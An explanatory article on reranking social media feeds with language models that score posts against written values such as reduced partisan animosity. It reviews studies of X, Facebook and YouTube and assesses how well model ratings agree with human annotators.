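# Language models that rerank social media feeds by written values

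## What click-trained feed ranking leaves out

Software selects and orders the posts in a social media feed for each reader. Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking. A statistical model estimates how likely the reader is to click, like, share, reply to or linger over each post, and the posts with the highest estimates go to the top. Since 2023, researchers have also tried ordering posts by a goal written in ordinary words, such as less contempt between supporters of rival parties. A large language model (a model trained on huge amounts of text, like those behind ChatGPT) scores each post against the goal. A reranker, a program that reorders the posts already chosen for a feed, then moves posts up or down according to their scores.

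Much of this research concerns affective polarization, which is dislike of people in the opposing political party rather than disagreement with them on policy. Researchers commonly measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which people rate their feelings toward a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

Commercial systems differ in detail but mostly follow similar principles, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a synthesis whose authors include people who work on large recommenders. X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has twice published a description of its system.

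The software first narrows down the posts to consider. Twitter reported in 2023 that users published roughly 500 million posts a day. For each request, the system gathered about 1,500 candidates for the feed, about half of them from accounts the user followed. X (2026) describes a similar split in the notes to its published code for the "For You" feed. To find posts from accounts the user didn't follow, one model turns the user's past behaviour into a vector (a long list of numbers), another turns each post into a vector, and the system picks the posts whose vectors best match the user's.

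A second model then estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this reader will take each of 15 actions. Eleven are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, opening the author's profile or simply dwelling on the post. The other four are marking a post "not interested", muting or blocking its author, and reporting it. The system multiplies each probability p by a weight w and adds up the results:

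score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Unwelcome actions have negative weights, so a post that the reader will probably report ranks lower. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) relayed one reading of Twitter's 2023 formula in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like counted half as much as a retweet. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that platforms change these numbers often. He also judged the overall design to be standard on most major platforms.

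Finally, X applies rules that add variety. It lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network, selects the highest-scoring posts, and removes spam, gore and similar content.

"Optimized for engagement" is a simplification, because platforms have long used other criteria as well, as Bernstein, Christin and colleagues point out in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (2023). Facebook, for example, surveyed users about particular posts and built models to demote the ones people disliked even when they were likely to click on them. But engineers test ranking changes mainly against figures such as daily active users, so engagement also strongly influences which of these additions survive.

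### Two posts with the same score

Suppose a ranking model scores two posts about a housing bill for the same reader. One calls the bill's supporters traitors who deserve whatever is coming to them. The other argues that the bill will raise rents and asks its supporters what they would change. The model predicts a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a repost and a 2% chance of a reply for each post. The weights for those actions are 1, 2 and 10, so both posts score 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.27.

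Changing the weights can't put the civil post on top when every predicted probability is the same for both posts, because their sums are then equal under any set of weights. Lowering the weight on replies from 10 to 1, for example, reduces both scores to 0.09. The rule against repeated authors doesn't separate the posts either, and neither would be removed as spam or gore.

The pair is invented, but its equal engagement is plausible. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) examined the feeds of X users in the summer of 2024 and found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts. Among political posts, however, those full of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes drew no more engagement than moderate ones. This exploratory analysis compared averages, and individual readers will differ.

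More often, the predictions for two posts differ somewhat, and changing the weights can move hostile posts, though crudely. If a hostile post draws more replies and a civil one more likes, a lower weight on replies will put the civil post ahead, but it will also push down a neighbour's request for a plumber, which draws plenty of replies too. X seems to have made an adjustment of this sort. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, who said that angry replies had been causing people to see more ragebait. The remedy he described was to boost the reply prediction fifteenfold for posts by friends. He claimed a large drop in ragebait, but Engadget's writer was not convinced. Either way, X adjusted a prediction about replies among friends, and any change in hostility was a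 by-product.

Negative weights on blocking and reporting work better for some readers, but they depend on predicting what each reader will do. A reader who agrees with a post calling a bill's supporters traitors has no reason to report it.

Engagement also doesn't always mean approval. People reply to things that annoy them, and a single "reply" prediction covers both furious and friendly replies. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values and compared each person's answers with the posts in their two feeds, the algorithmic one and the one limited to accounts they follow. The algorithmic feed was more likely to amplify posts at odds with the user's values, according to *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) by Stanford HAI, the university institute that helped fund the study.

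### Missing information and missing control

A ranker trained on engagement has no separate variable for a socially important property of posts, such as contempt for opponents, so nobody can raise or lower that property directly. A platform can still detect some properties outside the ranking score. X, for example, runs separate classifiers for spam, post categories and policy violations, but they serve purposes other than choosing between two permitted posts about a housing bill.

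Click-trained models very likely do contain some trace of hostility, and the claim does not imply otherwise. *Bridging Systems* (2023) observes that the vectors inside modern recommenders summarize each user's behaviour and so, by implication, the user's opinions and worldview. *Tube2Vec* (2023) tested something close to this, though for political leaning rather than hostility, on YouTube channels with known political labels. Vectors derived from recommendations tracked the channels' left–right position with a rank correlation of 0.49, somewhat better than vectors derived from the channels' content (0.37).

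*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) measures hostility more directly. Kalra worked with a TikTok-like platform in India whose algorithm uses people's past engagement with similar posts to choose what will keep them online. She identified toxic posts aimed at the country's Muslim minority by combining the platform's own "political" label with an abuse score from a Google tool. Under the normal algorithm, the users with the most toxic exposure beforehand saw 38 such posts in a month, and those with the least saw 10. Kalra gave two million users randomly chosen posts instead. Toxic views fell by 49% among the users with the most prior exposure and rose by about three posts among those with the least. The normal algorithm had evidently been directing toxic posts to the people who engaged with them, though its stated target was only time spent.

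Click-trained ranking may lack information or control. Information is missing if the model's vectors don't distinguish contempt from civility, in which case no adjustment will bring the distinction out. Control is missing if the vectors contain the distinction but nobody has found it, named it and attached a setting to it.

Researchers can test whether a recommender fails to represent an attribute or represents it but gives users no way to control it. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (2022) starts with a recommender trained on ratings and a small set of items that users have tagged with some loose attribute, then tests whether the recommender's vectors already represent that attribute. If they do, the problem was a lack of control. Newer work looks for attributes without starting from tags. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an additional network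 that rewrites a dense vector as a much longer one with most entries at zero, in the hope that each nonzero entry will correspond to one recognizable concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) reported that changing these entries altered recommendations in ways that matched their interpretation, and *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) describes the result as "interpretable knobs". This work weakens any claim that click-trained models are uncontrollable in principle.

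It doesn't dispose of the problem. If the same people treat the hostile and the civil post in the same way, a model trained purely on their behaviour has nothing from which to learn the difference, and there will be no knob to find. Even where a pattern does turn up, somebody has to decide what it means. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, proved a result of this kind for Community Notes, the X feature that attaches crowd-written fact-checks to posts. In their model a reviewer's rating of a note is

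r = q + u × v

where q is the note's quality, v its political leaning and u the leaning of the reviewer. Now pick any number γ, subtract it from every reviewer's u and add γ × v to every note's q. Not one rating changes. But the ranking by quality can. In their example a left-leaning note (v = −1) has quality 0.8 and a right-leaning note (v = 1) has 0.6; with γ = 1 these become −0.2 and 1.6, and the worse note comes out ahead. Ratings alone cannot settle which ranking is right, because they don't fix which reviewer counts as neutral. The proof is about explicit ratings, so it applies to clicks only by analogy, but it is a good reason for caution about any hidden factor that goes by the name of "quality" or "hostility".

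### Earlier substitutes and the 2020 election experiments

Researchers who wanted calmer feeds had no direct measure of hostility, so they changed things that were easy to change. They sorted posts by time, showed people fewer sources that shared their politics, or added posts from the other side for balance.

The best-known tests took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns both. According to the summary by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Changing people's exposure to like-minded sources on Facebook had no detectable effect on either. Piccardi and colleagues cite two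 other field experiments that showed people more from the opposing party, one of which reduced polarization while the other increased it.

Piccardi and colleagues suggest that these experiments had little effect on how people feel about their political opponents because the interventions were too diffuse, though the results could also mean that feeds matter little to those feelings. A chronological feed still includes recent insults, and a balanced feed may introduce people to the other party through its angriest members. On this view, the experiments changed the source and timing of posts when they should have changed what the posts express. The same team later tested that idea with a language-model reranker on X.

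In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Those who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed shifted toward conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Moving the other way had no comparable effect, probably because people on the algorithmic feed had started following conservative activists and kept following them after the switch. The Meta study's null result from turning the algorithm off therefore doesn't prove that the algorithm never had an effect. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization in either direction, which agrees with the Meta results.

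Kalra's experiment also gives reason to doubt that cleaner feeds would achieve much. Showing random posts reduced views of toxic posts by 27% overall, but survey answers on political attitudes did not differ between the groups. It also cut time on the platform by 35%, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

### The proposal to encode societal values

In a 2023 commentary, Bernstein and colleagues argued that every feed algorithm already embeds values, since it has to treat some posts as better than others. But these values centre on the individual's agency, enjoyment and stimulation. Effects on society, such as the health of its democracy, are considered late and piecemeal, usually after something has gone wrong. They proposed making societal values explicit objectives of the ranking. A companion article, Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), contrasts this with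 indirect methods like balancing conservative and liberal items.

One method for building values into feed ranking borrows from social science, which has spent decades turning vague ideas into survey questions and coding rules that different people can apply consistently. An engineer picks an established measure of a value, converts it into an automated model, checks the model's ratings against those of human annotators and adds it to the feed algorithm. For example, Jia and colleagues turned a scale of antidemocratic attitudes into instructions for a language model.

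*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) had already described how platforms build values into recommenders. People identify an outcome, make it a concept, find a metric for it, and use the metric to adjust the ranking. Bernstein and colleagues added the argument that language models made it practical to measure a much wider range of concepts.

Suppose a model rates the hostility of the two housing posts from 0 to 1, giving the first 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the platform subtracts a tenth of that rating from each post's score. The hostile post drops from 0.27 to 0.18, while the civil one drops from 0.27 to 0.26. The platform now has a measure of hostility and a weight that sets how much it affects the ranking. At least one public feed works similarly, though it rewards a good quality instead of penalizing a bad one. Jonathan Stray, in AT Protocol's *MySky* (2026), describes a feed on the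 social network Bluesky that scores each post for predicted engagement and for how "constructive" it is. The two scores count equally unless the user changes the setting.

Bernstein and colleagues acknowledged that somebody has to choose the values, and that it is not obvious a chief executive should. They also acknowledged that values conflict. Facebook once reweighted its feed to encourage "meaningful interactions" between friends and ended up spreading more misinformation. The companion article is more optimistic about such conflicts and suggests that algorithms could do better on several values at once by modelling them directly, but this was a conjecture, illustrated with a graph and not supported by data.

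The commentary describes another Facebook episode that poses a harder problem. The company had a way to identify posts that its users considered "bad for the world", and it tried ranking them lower. It dropped the change because people used the site less.

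## Writing a social goal as instructions to a language model

Before a platform can subtract a hostility rating from a post's score, someone has to tell the model what counts as hostility. A request for "less hostility" doesn't specify whether sarcasm, an angry post about a real injustice, or an insult aimed at a football team should count. Two research teams took their definitions from published research. One wrote detailed instructions for a single goal, and the other compiled short definitions of 78 values.

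### From a survey scale to a prompt

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) call their method a societal objective function. An objective function is the quantity that an algorithm maximizes or minimizes. A societal one comes from a construct, a concept that social scientists have defined and learned to measure.

Jia and colleagues chose antidemocratic attitudes as their target. Jan Voelkel and colleagues had already compiled eight measures of such attitudes for a "megastudy" that tested 25 interventions on 32,059 people. The set is now known as AAPA, short for antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity. Voelkel's team asked people about themselves, for instance how comfortable they would be with close friends from the other party. Those survey questions can't be applied directly to Facebook posts, so Jia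 and colleagues needed rules for judging posts.

The researchers began with human ratings. From 10,000 political posts published on Facebook in January 2023, they drew 405 that covered a wide range of engagement. Two members of the team wrote coding rules for each of the eight factors and rated every post 1 (no sign of it), 2 (some) or 3 (strong) on each, for a total between 8 and 24. Most of the rules came from the earlier research, but the team added some while developing the scheme. One addition, a check for "emotion or exaggeration", is in all eight sets of rules.

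The team then turned the rules into prompts for GPT-4. The prompt for partisan animosity defines it as "dislike for opposing partisans" and has the model check for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post gets a 1 if it has neither, a 2 if it has one, and a 3 if it has both. The model returns the rating, followed by a reason. The prompt is zero-shot, meaning it includes no sample posts with correct answers. The team refined the wording on 205 of the posts and kept the other 200 for a final test.

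The earlier housing post that calls the bill's supporters traitors would get a 3 for partisan animosity, and the one that asks them what they would change would get a 1.

The table below lists all eight factors, with shortened survey questions. The last column omits emotion or exaggeration because it applies to every factor.

| Factor | Definition | Example survey question | What else the model checks for |
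|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of opposing partisans | How warmly do you feel toward the other party? | Partisan name-calling |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles for partisan gain | Should your party reject election results if it loses? | Support for such practices; partisan name-calling |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violent tactics against opposing partisans | Is your party right to use violence if the other party wins more races? | Support for such violence; partisan name-calling |
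| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to ignore undemocratic practices to elect one's own side | Would you vote for a candidate who said your party should reject election defeats? | Support for such candidates; partisan name-calling |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | Resistance to working across party lines | Would you like to see representatives of both parties work together? | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust |
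| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | Can you trust most people, or do you need to be very careful? | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust |
| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with opposing partisans | Would you be comfortable with close friends from the other party? | Terms that increase distrust, hate or prejudice; events that damage communities, such as a mass shooting |
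| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Skepticism of facts that favour the other party's worldview | Did the other party's president lawfully win the election? | One-sided facts, or a political stance on a controversial issue |

These rules give some odd results when applied literally. For example, a mayor's ecstatic post about a new library would score 2 on six of the factors for emotion alone. The rules for the other two factors don't cover emotion alone, so if the model gave the minimum of 1 for each, the post's total would be 14.

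A calm post might propose that a party close polling stations in areas that support its opponents. This endorses an undemocratic practice without insults or emotion, and the rules have no rating for that combination. Even if the model gives the post a 3 on that factor and a 2 for taking a political stance, the total is only 11, so the mayor's post would rank as more antidemocratic.

Human judges read rules less literally. Jia and colleagues' coders gave 99% of the test posts the lowest rating on support for undemocratic practices. They rated about a quarter of posts, on average, above the lowest level on the six more common factors. It is therefore very unlikely that they treated every emotional post as partial support for undemocratic practices. They evidently used common sense to fill gaps in the written rules, and a model given the same rules may fill those gaps differently.

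Piccardi and colleagues later adapted the prompts for GPT-3.5 and simplified the scoring. Their model marks each factor as present or absent, and a post with at least four of the eight counts as AAPA. Partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts tended to appear together in the feeds they studied. A post with only these four factors counts as AAPA, even though it doesn't support undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates or violence.

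### Building a library of 78 values

*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension of the same name that lets users choose from many values and reorders their X feeds accordingly. The library of values draws on six published systems. Three are general: Milton Rokeach's survey of personal values, Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. The other three concern online life: the list in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a survey of what Reddit members value in their communities, and a study of how people respond to tourism posts on the Chinese network Weibo.

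The six systems supplied 145 values in total. Two researchers separately checked each value against three criteria, then met to resolve their differences. A value had to concern the content of a post, which ruled out "control over your recommender". A reader had to be able to recognize it from that post alone, which ruled out "diversity of content". The judgement also could not depend heavily on who was reading, which ruled out "personal preferences". The researchers thought values that depended heavily on the reader could be left to engagement-based ranking.

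The checks left 111 values. The Reddit list shrank the most, losing 20 of its 29 entries, while Rokeach's lost four of 36. Much of what people value in an online community, such as its size, does not appear in any single post.

The researchers next removed platform-specific details from the definitions but otherwise kept the original wording. For example, they cut the references to tourism marketing from "Caring for others". The model is given a list of values with their definitions and rates how far a post "reflects" each one: 0 for not at all or unclear, 1 for weakly, 2 for strongly. The prompt contains no checklist like the ones Jia and colleagues wrote.

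Finally, the team merged overlapping values. They collected about 480 posts from the feed of each of 100 X users, had the model label the posts for all 111 values, and sampled 100 posts for each value. They then calculated the correlation between every pair of values, which is 0 when two values have no tendency to occur together and 1 when they match perfectly. If the correlation was at least 0.6, they merged the pair and kept whichever value came first. These mergers, such as "Happiness" into "Cheerful", reduced the list to 78 values.

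Correlation is an imperfect test of whether two values are the same. Different values can appear in the same posts, and a model that fails to distinguish two values will make them look identical. The result also depends on the order of merging. If B overlaps with both A and C, but A and C don't overlap with each other, starting from A leaves A and C, while starting from B leaves only B. Kolluri and colleagues accept that merging may erase real distinctions because they want a list short enough to use.

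Jia and colleagues instead added overlapping factors together. Their checklists for opposition to bipartisan cooperation and for social distrust are identical, so a single insult can count twice.

Kolluri and colleagues cite accuracy as an example of a value they filtered out of their library because checking it requires outside facts, yet "accuracy (factuality)" is in the final list of 78. A model given only the post can judge whether the post sounds reliable, and perhaps compare it with what the model learned in training, but it can't look up this morning's news.

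### Goals that no single post can meet

The values that Kolluri and colleagues filtered out may be as important as the ones they kept. User control over a recommender, for example, is a property of the software, so reading a feed's posts can't reveal whether users have it, even if many of the posts praise user control.

Diversity depends on which posts appear together. Suppose there are four posts about the housing bill, two for it and two against, and a platform wants the top two places to show both sides. A model gives each post a fixed score. Leaving ties aside, one of the four has the lowest score. If a reader's candidate posts are that one and the two from the opposing side, the opposing posts fill both top places and the goal fails. No choice of scores avoids this, however accurately the model interprets the posts, because a post's score doesn't depend on what else is in the feed.

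Platforms get around the problem with additional rules. For example, X's penalty for repeated authors depends on which other posts are waiting to be shown. An engineer could also have a language model judge the whole list of candidate posts together. Kolluri and colleagues leave feed-level values to future work, partly because their extension only receives posts that X has already selected.

The same limit affects partisan animosity. Jia and colleagues worry about it "in large doses", and the size of the dose depends on the whole feed. A model that scores posts separately gives a furious post the same rating whether it appears alone among recipes and holiday photographs or as one of fifty in a row.

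### Attitudes, expressions and effects

Voelkel's survey questions measure people's attitudes, while the prompts measure what posts express. Neither measures how a post affects its readers.

Jia and colleagues blur these distinctions when they write that their model estimates the "impact" of posts on antidemocratic attitudes. Most of their prompts concern what the message itself contains, though a few do require predicting effects, since the model has to identify terms that "reduce trust". The mention of mass shootings under social distance concerns an event in the world rather than the attitude of the author or the reader. Piccardi and colleagues define their target more carefully, as content that expresses support for the eight outcomes.

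A person's attitudes and posts are only loosely connected. Someone who rates the other party at 5 degrees out of 100 may post only about gardening, while someone with milder feelings may post insults because followers enjoy them. Evidence that a survey question accurately measures people's attitudes therefore doesn't show that the corresponding prompt accurately rates posts. Jia and colleagues had to test that separately by comparing GPT-4's ratings with their coders' ratings.

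A county election worker might post, "A caller told our clerk 'we know where you live' because he didn't like the count. This is disgusting, and he belongs in court." The prompt for partisan violence lists threatening messages to opponents as an example of such violence. The post quotes a threat, but its author condemns it, so a competent reader would find no support for violence. Under the rules, the post still gets a 2 because "disgusting" expresses emotion, while the same condemnation in a flat tone would get a 1.

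Piccardi and colleagues' system handles one version of this difficulty. When a post on X quotes another post, their software adds the quoted text after the label "Quoting:", which helps the model separate the author's words from somebody else's. But the software extracts only text, so if the election worker had posted a screenshot of the threat, the model would have received the worker's outraged words but not the threat that prompted them. Alexandria also sends images to the model.

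Even if a model interpreted a post exactly as its author meant it, the post's effect on readers would still be unknown. A reader who votes the same way as the caller may be ashamed of him, while a reader from the clerk's party may decide that the other side is dangerous and feel colder toward all its members. Factual reports can also polarize readers. "The governor says he will ignore the court's ruling on voting districts" expresses no support for anything undemocratic, but it may anger readers more than an insult would. Voters need to know this news, yet a ranker aimed purely at keeping readers calm would tend to bury it. Ranking posts by what they express protects accurate reporting better, though it will miss some posts that polarize people.

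Some evidence suggests that the eight factors differ in their effects. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that three of them predicted colder feelings toward the other party: partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and biased evaluation of facts. Such an analysis can easily miss the effect of a rare factor, so the other five may also have an effect. Still, the results suggest that counting all eight equally is a poor way to predict a post's effect.

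The translation is even less reliable for some of Alexandria's values. Hofstede developed his dimensions by comparing average answers across countries, but Alexandria applies them to individual posts. It defines individualism as "the degree to which individuals are integrated into groups", which describes a scale for comparing societies, so it is hard to say what a post would have to contain to reflect it strongly.

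The definition for "Spam, Reposts, Bots" is "Commenting on the presence of unwanted or automated content." Read literally, that covers a person complaining about bots but not the bots' advertisements. Test users chose to push down this value more often than most, so a model that applied the definition literally would push down the complaints and leave the spam. The model may well rely on the value's name instead, but then users can't predict the results from the definition.

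### Choosing the construct

Jia and colleagues argue that building on social scientists' work is far more productive than starting again, though they don't claim that antidemocratic attitudes are the only construct that matters or that their version of it is perfect. The precision that lets different people apply a coding rule consistently also helps when writing a prompt. Engineers can also learn from earlier studies what results to expect. Almost all the interventions in Voelkel's megastudy reduced partisan animosity, but support for undemocratic practices was harder to change. When Jia and colleagues found no effect on support for undemocratic practices in their own experiment, they could point to that earlier result.

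The argument is sound for the survey, but the survey's testing only partly supports the prompts. Voelkel's team tested questions about people's attitudes. Jia and colleagues added "emotion or exaggeration" as a sign of all eight factors, which nobody had tested before.

A more basic objection is that choosing the construct is already a political choice. Someone who believes the other party's programme is cruel may oppose any deal with it, and has every right to do so in a democracy. A ranker that treats opposition to bipartisan cooperation as antidemocratic puts that person at a disadvantage to people who like compromise. The prompt for biased evaluation of facts goes further, because it raises a post's rating merely for taking a political stance on a controversial issue, as most campaigning does.

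The survey questions are meant to be even-handed, so the party names are swapped to suit the respondent. One asks Republicans whether Joe Biden lawfully won in 2020 and Democrats whether Donald Trump lawfully won in 2016. Many people in both parties would say the two disputes aren't equivalent. Symmetrical rules also don't guarantee equal results. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds counted as AAPA, compared with 29% in Democrats' feeds. These figures describe the posts people were shown, not the posts they wrote, and they don't establish that the rules are biased.

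Jia and colleagues concede much of the objection. Their method doesn't determine which values to encode or who should decide, and they warn that bad actors could use it to spread harmful content. They also note that anger may be an appropriate response to injustice, and that protest is a critical part of politics. They propose balancing several values instead of pursuing one. But someone would have to decide how much each value counts, which is also a political choice.

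In Stanford HAI's *Building a Social Media Algorithm That Actually Promotes Societal Values* (2024), Michelle Lam, one of the study's lead authors, repeats Bernstein and colleagues' point that feeds already embed values. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that leaving the algorithm alone would be neutral, but it doesn't address the objection of someone who accepts the point and wants different values. Alexandria gives that person more values to choose from, but Kolluri and colleagues chose the six systems behind it, and some of their test users asked for values that the library didn't cover, such as accumulating wealth and queerness.

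## Scoring posts, and how far the scores can be trusted

A language model can score each post against a written goal, and software can then sort the posts by score. Some published systems ask the model for a yes or no, and others ask for a degree. The model can also order the whole list directly, without scoring each post.

### Questions, scales and cut-offs

Piccardi and colleagues ask GPT-3.5 their eight yes-or-no questions about political posts while the reader waits for the feed. A smaller, faster model first picks out these posts, since the questions make little sense for others. On 300 test posts, it found 90.5% of those that most human annotators called political. The software then sends the political posts to GPT-3.5 in groups of up to ten, with one request per question. Ten posts therefore take eight requests instead of 80, and the whole process adds about three seconds when a reader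 first opens the feed.

The cut-off of four factors puts posts with three and four yeses in different categories, though they differ by only one answer, and puts posts with four and eight yeses in the same category.

To save time, the software records a factor as absent if the request for it takes longer than eight seconds. A post with exactly four factors can therefore lose its label because of a slow connection rather than a misreading. The software also saves money by storing each post's score and reusing it for later readers, so a single misreading affects the post in every feed where it appears.

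In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) measure how strongly a post reflects each of the 19 basic values in a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including achievement, tradition, caring and tolerance. They use a single prompt to have GPT-4o rate the post on all 19, from 0 (not reflected) to 6 (strongly reflected). The prompt defines each value and includes two sample posts that the researchers rated by hand. They kept the values together because Schwartz's theory treats them as related, with some sharing a motive and others conflicting. The risk is that after giving a post a high rating for caring, the model will also rate it higher on the next value.

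A 0 on this scale can mean that the value is absent or that the post contradicts it. A post that mocks tolerance and a post about a late bus both get 0 for tolerance, so asking for more tolerance gives neither an advantage.

Kolluri and colleagues use a three-step scale, from absent to strong. With so few steps, the model has fewer fine distinctions to get wrong, but more posts get the same score.

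A model may also rate the same post differently on two occasions. A setting called temperature controls how random its choice of words is. Kolluri and colleagues set it to 0, which removes most of the variation. Jia and colleagues used 0.7 and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used 1, so some of their borderline posts could well have scored a point higher or lower on a second run.

### Ordering a whole list at once

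In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) have a language model reorder a whole list at once instead of scoring each item separately. They give the model summaries of ten YouTube videos that a person has just watched and of the 30 videos that YouTube recommended next, and it returns the 30 in a new order. In one version of the prompt, they ask only for a good match with the person's viewing. In another, they also ask for a broader range of topics and political views, and for conspiratorial or extreme videos to be ranked lower.

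A model that sees the whole list can rank for goals that no single post can meet, such as showing both sides of the debate over a housing bill near the top. It can also compare two similar posts directly, which is often easier than scoring each one separately.

The drawback of a ranked list is that nobody can check the intermediate steps. A video may rank twentieth because the model rated it extreme or because it was off topic. An engineer can choose how much each consideration counts when combining separate scores, but a list depends on the model's own weighting, which isn't always the same. Ghasemian and colleagues built artificial lists to test whether models ranked videos on the viewer's usual topic above or below those from the viewer's political side. Topic mattered more for abortion and immigration, while political side mattered more for elections.

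Lists also take more computation, because a model can score a post once for thousands of readers but must order a list separately for each reader's history. Ghasemian and colleagues had to summarize each video's transcript in at most 150 words to fit everything into the prompt.

### Checks against human ratings

Researchers usually test a scoring model by comparing its ratings with people's. The table gives the main result of each check.

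| Study | What the model rated | Who supplied the human ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Total AAPA score (8 to 24) of 200 Facebook posts | Two trained coders | Rank correlation of 0.75 |
| Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | 19 values (0 to 6) in about 4,500 X posts | At least four annotators per post | Mean error of 0.95, against 1.07 for a single annotator |
| Kolluri and colleagues | 12 values (0 to 2), about 30 X posts for each | Five annotators per post | 81.2% correct on whether a value was present; mean error of 0.45, against 0.61 for a single annotator |
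| Ghasemian and colleagues | Whether each of 300 videos was conspiratorial or extreme | Two annotators and an adjudicator | 62% precision, 88% recall |

A rank correlation is 1 when two sets of ratings put the posts in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The mean error is the average distance between a rating and the human average. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserve the flag, and recall is the share of deserving items that get one.

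Jia and colleagues' 0.75 is a good result for the total, but GPT-4 did badly on some of the eight factors behind it. Support for undemocratic practices was so rare that a program that always answered "1" would have matched the coders on about 198 of the 200 posts. GPT-4 matched them on 145, so it must have given higher ratings to more than 50 posts that the coders rated "1".

A likely cause is the rule that emotion or name-calling alone earns a 2. The undemocratic candidates factor is just as rare, but its prompt requires actual support for a 2, and GPT-4 matched the coders on 97.5% of posts for that factor. This suggests that GPT-4 applied the rule literally, though the two factors differ in more than the wording of their prompts.

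The total still agrees with the coders' ratings despite these failures, for two reasons. The rare factors barely vary in the coders' ratings, so they have little effect on how those ratings rank the posts. The eight checklists also overlap so much that an angry, insulting post scores high on all of them, with both the coders and the model. The 0.75 is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 recognizes partisan hostility than that it recognizes threats to democracy.

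Piccardi and colleagues overstate the result of this check when they write that their classifier is as accurate as trained annotators are consistent with each other. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, GPT-4 and the coders reached 0.78 on the total, while the two coders reached 0.90 with each other. The model also fell short of the coders on all eight factors except partisan violence. Piccardi and colleagues also changed the prompts and replaced the three-point ratings with yes or no, so the 0.75 doesn't directly measure how well their label of "at least four factors" works. Their choice of the cheaper GPT-3.5 is easier to defend, because in Jia and colleagues' test it did as well as GPT-4 on the total, with a correlation of 0.76.

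The figures from Ghasemian and colleagues describe a separate prompt, which labels videos so that the researchers can count how many bad ones each ranking promotes. The reranker itself produces no such labels. Random labelling errors would affect all the rankings they compare and would mostly make the differences between them harder to see. Errors shared by the labelling and reranking models would be worse. If both mistook a conspiracy video for ordinary news, the reranker would leave it near the top and the count would miss it.

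### When annotators disagree

A model comes closer to the average annotator than a single annotator does, but this test is easier than it sounds. Suppose five people rate a post for tolerance on the 0-to-6 scale. Three see an attack on a religious minority and give it 0, and two see a defence of women's rights and give it 6. The average is 2.4.

If three of five annotators answer 0 and two answer 6, the average is 2.4, and a model that answers 2 is off by only 0.4. The researchers calculate a single annotator's error by comparing each person with the average of the others. Each person who answered 0 is 3 points away, and each who answered 6 is 4.5 points away, for a mean error of 3.6. The model's error is therefore much smaller than a single annotator's, even though none of the five would accept its answer.

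The example is extreme, but the same arithmetic applies to milder disagreement. Any one person's rating includes that person's mistakes and opinions, and averaging reduces their effect. A model whose ratings stay near the middle will tend to beat individuals even if its ratings capture little about the post.

The significance of the result depends on why people disagree. If they were tired or skimmed the post, their average rating is more accurate than any one person's, and matching it is good evidence that the model scores posts well. If they disagree because they have different politics or come from different cultures, the average doesn't represent any real person's view. A platform could then report that its scores are as good as a human's even though a large minority of its users think they are wrong.

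Annotators disagree substantially in these studies. On caring, a single annotator in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' data was off by 1.62 points on average, and the model by 1.31. On preservation of nature, where people can usually tell whether a post is about the environment, a single annotator was off by 0.76 and the model by 0.59. In the paper's table, the model did worse than a single annotator on stimulation, achievement and personal security.

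Ghasemian and colleagues' two annotators reached an agreement of 0.44 on which videos were conspiratorial or extreme, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A third person settled their disagreements, so the model's 62% precision partly reflects how often it agreed with that person. Other political judgements are less contentious. Ratings from a prompt that placed videos on a scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings.

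Jia and colleagues' coders agreed much more closely, but they were members of the research team and had written the rules together. Their agreement shows that trained people can apply the rules consistently, not that ordinary Democrats and Republicans would accept the results. Kolluri and colleagues used outsiders, but all lived in the United States.

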